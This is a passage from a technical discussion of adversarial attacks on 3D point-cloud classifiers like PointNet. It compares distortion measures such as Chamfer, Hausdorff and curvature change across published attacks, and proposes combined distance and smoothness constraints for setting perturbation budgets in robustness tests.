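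The Eidos experiments test this more directly by changing the measure and keeping the rest of the attack the same. Eidos has no fixed budget. It follows the gradient until the classifier is wrong, then reduces the chosen measure while moving at right angles to the gradient of the classification loss, so that the classifier tends to stay wrong. If the classifier becomes correct again, Eidos returns to following the gradient. Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet with 1,000 objects from ten categories, and every version of the attack succeeded on all of them. Lower values in the table are better, and the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are squared and measured in one direction.

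| Measure minimised | Whole-cloud l2 norm | Chamfer (×10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff | Curvature change (×10⁻³) | KNN loss (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 0.071 | 0.61 | 0.0141 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.37 | 0.0093 | 1.6 | 1.56 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 1.58 | 0.0026 | 3.5 | 1.67 |
| Curvature change | 0.726 | 3.47 | 0.0507 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| All four | 0.337 | 0.88 | 0.0071 | 1.1 | 1.50 |

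Minimising the Hausdorff distance gave the largest curvature change, and minimising the curvature change gave the largest Hausdorff distance. This is plausibly because keeping the largest distance low encourages many small, unrelated movements that roughen the surface, while preserving curvature lets part of the surface move far if it keeps its shape. The Hausdorff distance is the closest of the four measures to an l-infinity limit, so this result supports the worry that limiting only the largest movement favours roughness.

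Minimising the l2 norm changed the curvature less than minimising the curvature change itself did. Combining the two gave a curvature change of 0.9 × 10⁻³, lower than any version in the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no combination was best on every measure. The single-measure versions used a fixed step size and the combinations an adaptive one, so small differences between the two groups may not come from the choice of measure.

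Some objects are much more distorted than the averages suggest. If every cloud in the l2 version had a norm of 0.071, no squared Hausdorff distance could exceed 0.005, but the average is 0.0141. Zhang and colleagues found a few clouds with norms around 2. They therefore also plot the share of successful attacks that stay below each level of distortion, so readers can see how many objects would meet a given limit.

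The KNN loss is meant to detect stray points, but it did so poorly in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attacks on PointNet. SI-Adv had the best KNN loss of the four attacks, 1.20 × 10⁻³, but the worst Hausdorff distance, and Zhang and colleagues thought from pictures that it tended to produce more outliers than Eidos. Part of the reason is that the loss averages over points, so a point whose neighbours are all 0.2 away adds only 0.04/1024, about 3% of SI-Adv's total.

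Chamfer and Hausdorff distances can also disagree when an attack moves few points. Kim and colleagues compared their attack on PointNet with one that moves randomly selected points:

| Attack | Points moved | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 36 | 0.00016 | 0.0188 | 89.4% |
| Random selection | 413 | 0.00075 | 0.0025 | 55.6% |

Their attack is almost five times better by Chamfer distance but more than seven times worse by Hausdorff distance. Hausdorff distance seems the better guide to visibility here, because a displacement of 0.0025 is close to the smallest that people could see in the display described earlier, no matter how many points move that far. Kim and colleagues also observed that the Hausdorff distance led to fewer outliers than the Chamfer distance.

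### Could a measure fitted to human ratings set the budget?

None of the formulas above comes with a threshold below which people notice no change. Wen and colleagues propose another score that approximates the greatest curvature anywhere on the object. They relate it to measures of how attractive people find a shape because both favour smooth surfaces, but this doesn't establish that the score predicts what people notice. Their preference study compared whole attacks, so it can't show how much each penalty contributed or what score would be low enough for changes to go unnoticed.

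To fit a quality metric to human ratings, researchers collect scores for many distorted clouds, then adjust a formula or train a network until it predicts each cloud's average score. *Point Cloud Quality Assessment* describes ratings that suit this purpose. With such a metric, someone could raise ε for each object until the worst perturbation found fell below an acceptable quality score, which would probably give a potted plant a larger budget than a table.

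That procedure has several weaknesses. A high rating doesn't establish that a change is invisible, so the acceptable score would have to come from a detection experiment. The rated clouds were also dense enough to appear without holes, unlike a cloud of 1,024 dots, and compression errors don't resemble displacements chosen to fool a classifier. If the metric is a neural network, an attacker who knows it could look for perturbations that fool both the metric and the classifier. A metric trained on existing ratings could help researchers decide which clouds to show to people, but I wouldn't use it to set ε.

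The forced-choice experiment proposed earlier could provide better evidence for the simpler formulas. Researchers would compute every measure for each perturbed cloud and check which one best predicts whether participants pick out that cloud. Comparing clouds with the same ε would be most useful, because the budget can't explain differences in detection among them. If the combination of two-way Hausdorff distance and curvature change predicted detection well, a limit on both would have better support than any budget published so far.

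### A hard cap together with a shape measure

A hard cap without a shape measure still allows a smooth sphere to become spiky. With a shape penalty but no cap, an attack can move a few points far despite the large penalty if doing so changes the classifier's answer. Lou and colleagues argue that such penalties will always fail to constrain some points when an object is hard to misclassify. Wen and colleagues present the penalty and a fixed distance limit as equivalent formulations, but in practice only the limit guarantees a maximum distance for each object.

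Combining a cap with shape penalties works only if the cap is tight enough to limit the perturbation. Topo-ADV combines its cap of 0.55 with several shape penalties and still has a Hausdorff distance of 0.23. Lowering the cap to 0.05 would guarantee a Hausdorff distance of at most 0.05, and the penalties could then reduce roughness within that limit. The attack might succeed less often, which is a legitimate result of a robustness test.

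A limit on shape can also be hard instead of a penalty. For example, a researcher could require neighbouring points to move almost together:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta_i - \delta_j\|_2 \le c\,\|p_i - p_j\|_2 \quad\text{for neighbours } i, j$$

With ε = 0.05 and c = 0.18, the displacements of neighbours 0.111 apart could differ by at most 0.02, which limits the tilt between them to about 10 degrees. The enlarged sphere would pass, since its ratio is 0.05. The spiky sphere has a ratio of about 0.9 and would fail until the attacker shrank every displacement to a fifth of its size. The rule would also help with the thin tabletop if the program counts points on opposite faces as neighbours, because faces 0.037 apart could approach each other by less than 0.007.

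Under this rule, as under the plain budget, any average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed. The allowed region is therefore convex, and PGD has a single nearest point to return to after each step. Limits on Chamfer or Hausdorff distance lack this property because a point's nearest neighbour in the other cloud can change as the point moves. Projection under this rule would still be slower than clipping coordinates, and verification methods built for simple boxes would need adapting.

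The rule would also forbid many harmless slides along a flat surface, where neighbouring points may move in different directions without changing the shape. Applying the rule only to movement along the normals would allow those slides, but they could create clumps and bare patches, which would need a separate limit. Like ε, c needs testing on people, since a 10-degree tilt may be invisible on a leaf but obvious on a polished tabletop.
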